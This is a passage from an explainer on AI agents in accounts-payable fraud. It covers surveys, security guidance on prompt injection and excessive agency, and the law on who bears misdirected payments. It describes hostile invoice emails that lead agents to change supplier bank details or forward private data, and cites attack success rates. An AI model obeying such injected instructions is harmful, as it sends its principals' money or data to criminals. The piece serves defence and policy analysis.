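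The survey's headline figure has a similar problem. The 70% includes both respondents who had experienced a fraud attempt in the past two years and those who could not rule one out, and a careful person can rarely be sure there was no attempt.

Teams with mostly manual invoice handling lost money in 42% of known fraud attempts, highly automated teams in 30%, and teams that mixed the two in 22%. The mixed teams may have done best because people and software catch different frauds. The gap could also reflect differences in company size or in how many attempts each team noticed, so it is weak evidence that adding people to an automated process would cut losses.

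PYMNTS Intelligence's *Accounts Payable Fraud in the Age of AI*, a November 2026 study produced with the payments software firm Bottomline, surveyed 150 American treasury and finance executives. Only 12%, or about 18 people, strongly agreed that their approval controls keep up with the speed and volume of payments. Others may have agreed less strongly, so the remaining 88% don't necessarily think their controls are failing. In the same survey, 68% said AI gives fraudsters the upper hand. That figure measures executives' concern about fraud, and Bottomline has a commercial interest in that concern.

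### What official guidance recommends

Official advice mostly supports limiting what a fooled agent can do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. It described language models as "inherently confusable" deputies, a variation on Hardy's "confused deputy". It recommends using ordinary software to restrict what the system can do, and says that a task may be unsuitable for a language model if the company can't accept the remaining risk. Changing a supplier's bank details based on an email seems likely to be such a task.

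OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list for language-model applications. It also lists "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. In one of its examples, an assistant that only needs to read mail can also send it, so a hostile email gets it to forward private information. The October 2026 invoice emails attempted something very similar. OWASP recommends removing the unneeded tool, having the receiving system check every action, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions.

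NIST, the US standards agency, has long included separation of duties and least privilege (giving each account only the access it needs) in its general catalogue of security controls. In August 2025 it proposed adapting the catalogue to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents.

NIST's AI safety institute also published advice on testing in January 2025, reporting that newly developed attacks raised the success rate against one agent from 11% to 81%. Repeating attacks up to 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. A company that tests its agent only once with each hostile invoice could therefore badly underestimate its risk.

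This guidance is sensible but general, and it is mostly voluntary for private companies. Companies that follow its advice on human approval also need to limit the number of approvals, or their reviewers will be overloaded, like the one who gets 31 alerts a day.

### Who bears a misdirected payment

A company that pays a criminal instead of its supplier generally still owes the supplier. It may be able to recover the money from its bank, the receiving bank or the supplier, but its legal rights against them are often limited.

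In the United States, most states' commercial codes let a receiving bank rely on the account number alone unless it actually knows that the name doesn't match. The metal fabricator Studco sent about $559,000 to a fraudster's account at a credit union after an email falsely announced a supplier's new bank details. The credit union's software generated a warning about the mismatch, but it produced hundreds or thousands of such warnings a day, and nobody read this one. In 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that an unread warning wasn't actual knowledge, so Studco lost the case.

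The buyer and supplier may also dispute which of them bears the loss. In 2018, another appeals court considered a case in which a car dealer had paid about $736,000 to criminals who had broken into the selling dealer's email. It sent the case back for the lower court to decide which dealer had been in the better position to prevent the fraud. A buyer that had let an agent change bank details without a phone call to confirm them would probably find it harder to argue that the supplier was in the better position.

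British law gives consumers much more protection than it gives most businesses. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that a bank must normally carry out a payment its customer has clearly authorised, even if a fraudster deceived the customer. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse many victims up to a maximum of £85,000, but the only businesses covered are those with fewer than ten employees and a small turnover or balance sheet.

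The requirement covers Faster Payments and CHAPS, the system for large same-day transfers, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026). It doesn't cover Bacs, the slower system that many companies use to pay suppliers.

Requiring banks to reimburse victims seems to have reduced fraud among those the policy covers. The Payment Systems Regulator commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate its own policy, and Frontier's *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* estimates that fraud losses over Faster Payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports that banks now reimburse 97% of claims within the policy's scope and 65% of all claims.

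In the European Union, who bears the loss depends partly on the payee check. A bank that did the check properly isn't liable if the payer supplied the wrong account number. It must refund the payer if its failure to do the check caused the misdirected payment. A company that ignores a mismatch warning will therefore usually bear the loss.

A new EU payments law would extend refunds to consumers deceived by someone posing as their own bank, according to the law firm Freshfields. The extension would not cover ordinary supplier fraud. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reports that member states' governments adopted the law on 29 October 2026. A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, with a final vote due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026)). Most of its rules would not apply before mid-2028, and the new payee-check rules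 would start later, 27 months after the law enters into force, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*.

For now, customers bear most fraud losses in at least one EU country. Irish payment users bore €84 million of the €112.7 million lost to fraud in 2025, about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

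### When an agent approved it

Payment law distinguishes payments the customer authorised from those it did not, and banks generally have to refund more of the unauthorised ones. A payment made by a deceived agent doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the company gave the agent its login and permission to pay suppliers, but nobody there decided to pay the criminal.

The company will probably bear the loss in most such cases. Under American law, a bank that follows a reasonable security procedure agreed with its customer can usually treat a payment order as the customer's own, and an agent using the company's credentials would pass that procedure. American law also recognises that software can make a binding contract without a person reviewing it. European banks could argue that the company consented when it gave the agent access.

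It is also unclear whether very small British businesses are protected when a scam deceives their AI agent instead of the owner. Frontier Economics defines the relevant scam as one where "a consumer is manipulated, deceived or persuaded into authorising a payment", which assumes that a person made the decision. If a shop's agent accepted a false invoice and the owner never saw it, the bank might argue that nobody had deceived the owner, although it would be odd for the owner to lose protection by using software that was easier to fool.

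A company might try to recover the money from the firm that sold it the agent. The result would depend on the contract and on who chose the agent's permissions. A vendor could reasonably object that it hadn't told the customer to let one agent both edit bank details and release payments.

Disputes could also involve dishonest customers. Srivastava and Paul expect some to make a payment and then falsely claim that their agent acted without permission. They consider such a claim impossible to disprove today because nothing records what the customer delegated to the agent. A signed record of the agent's permissions would help, but it might show only that the agent was allowed to pay suppliers, not whether that included a supplier whose bank details a criminal had changed.

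PYMNTS reports in *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) that Britain's financial regulator plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. Until such rules exist, a company's best evidence in a dispute will be its own records of what the agent read, which warnings it received and who set its permissions.
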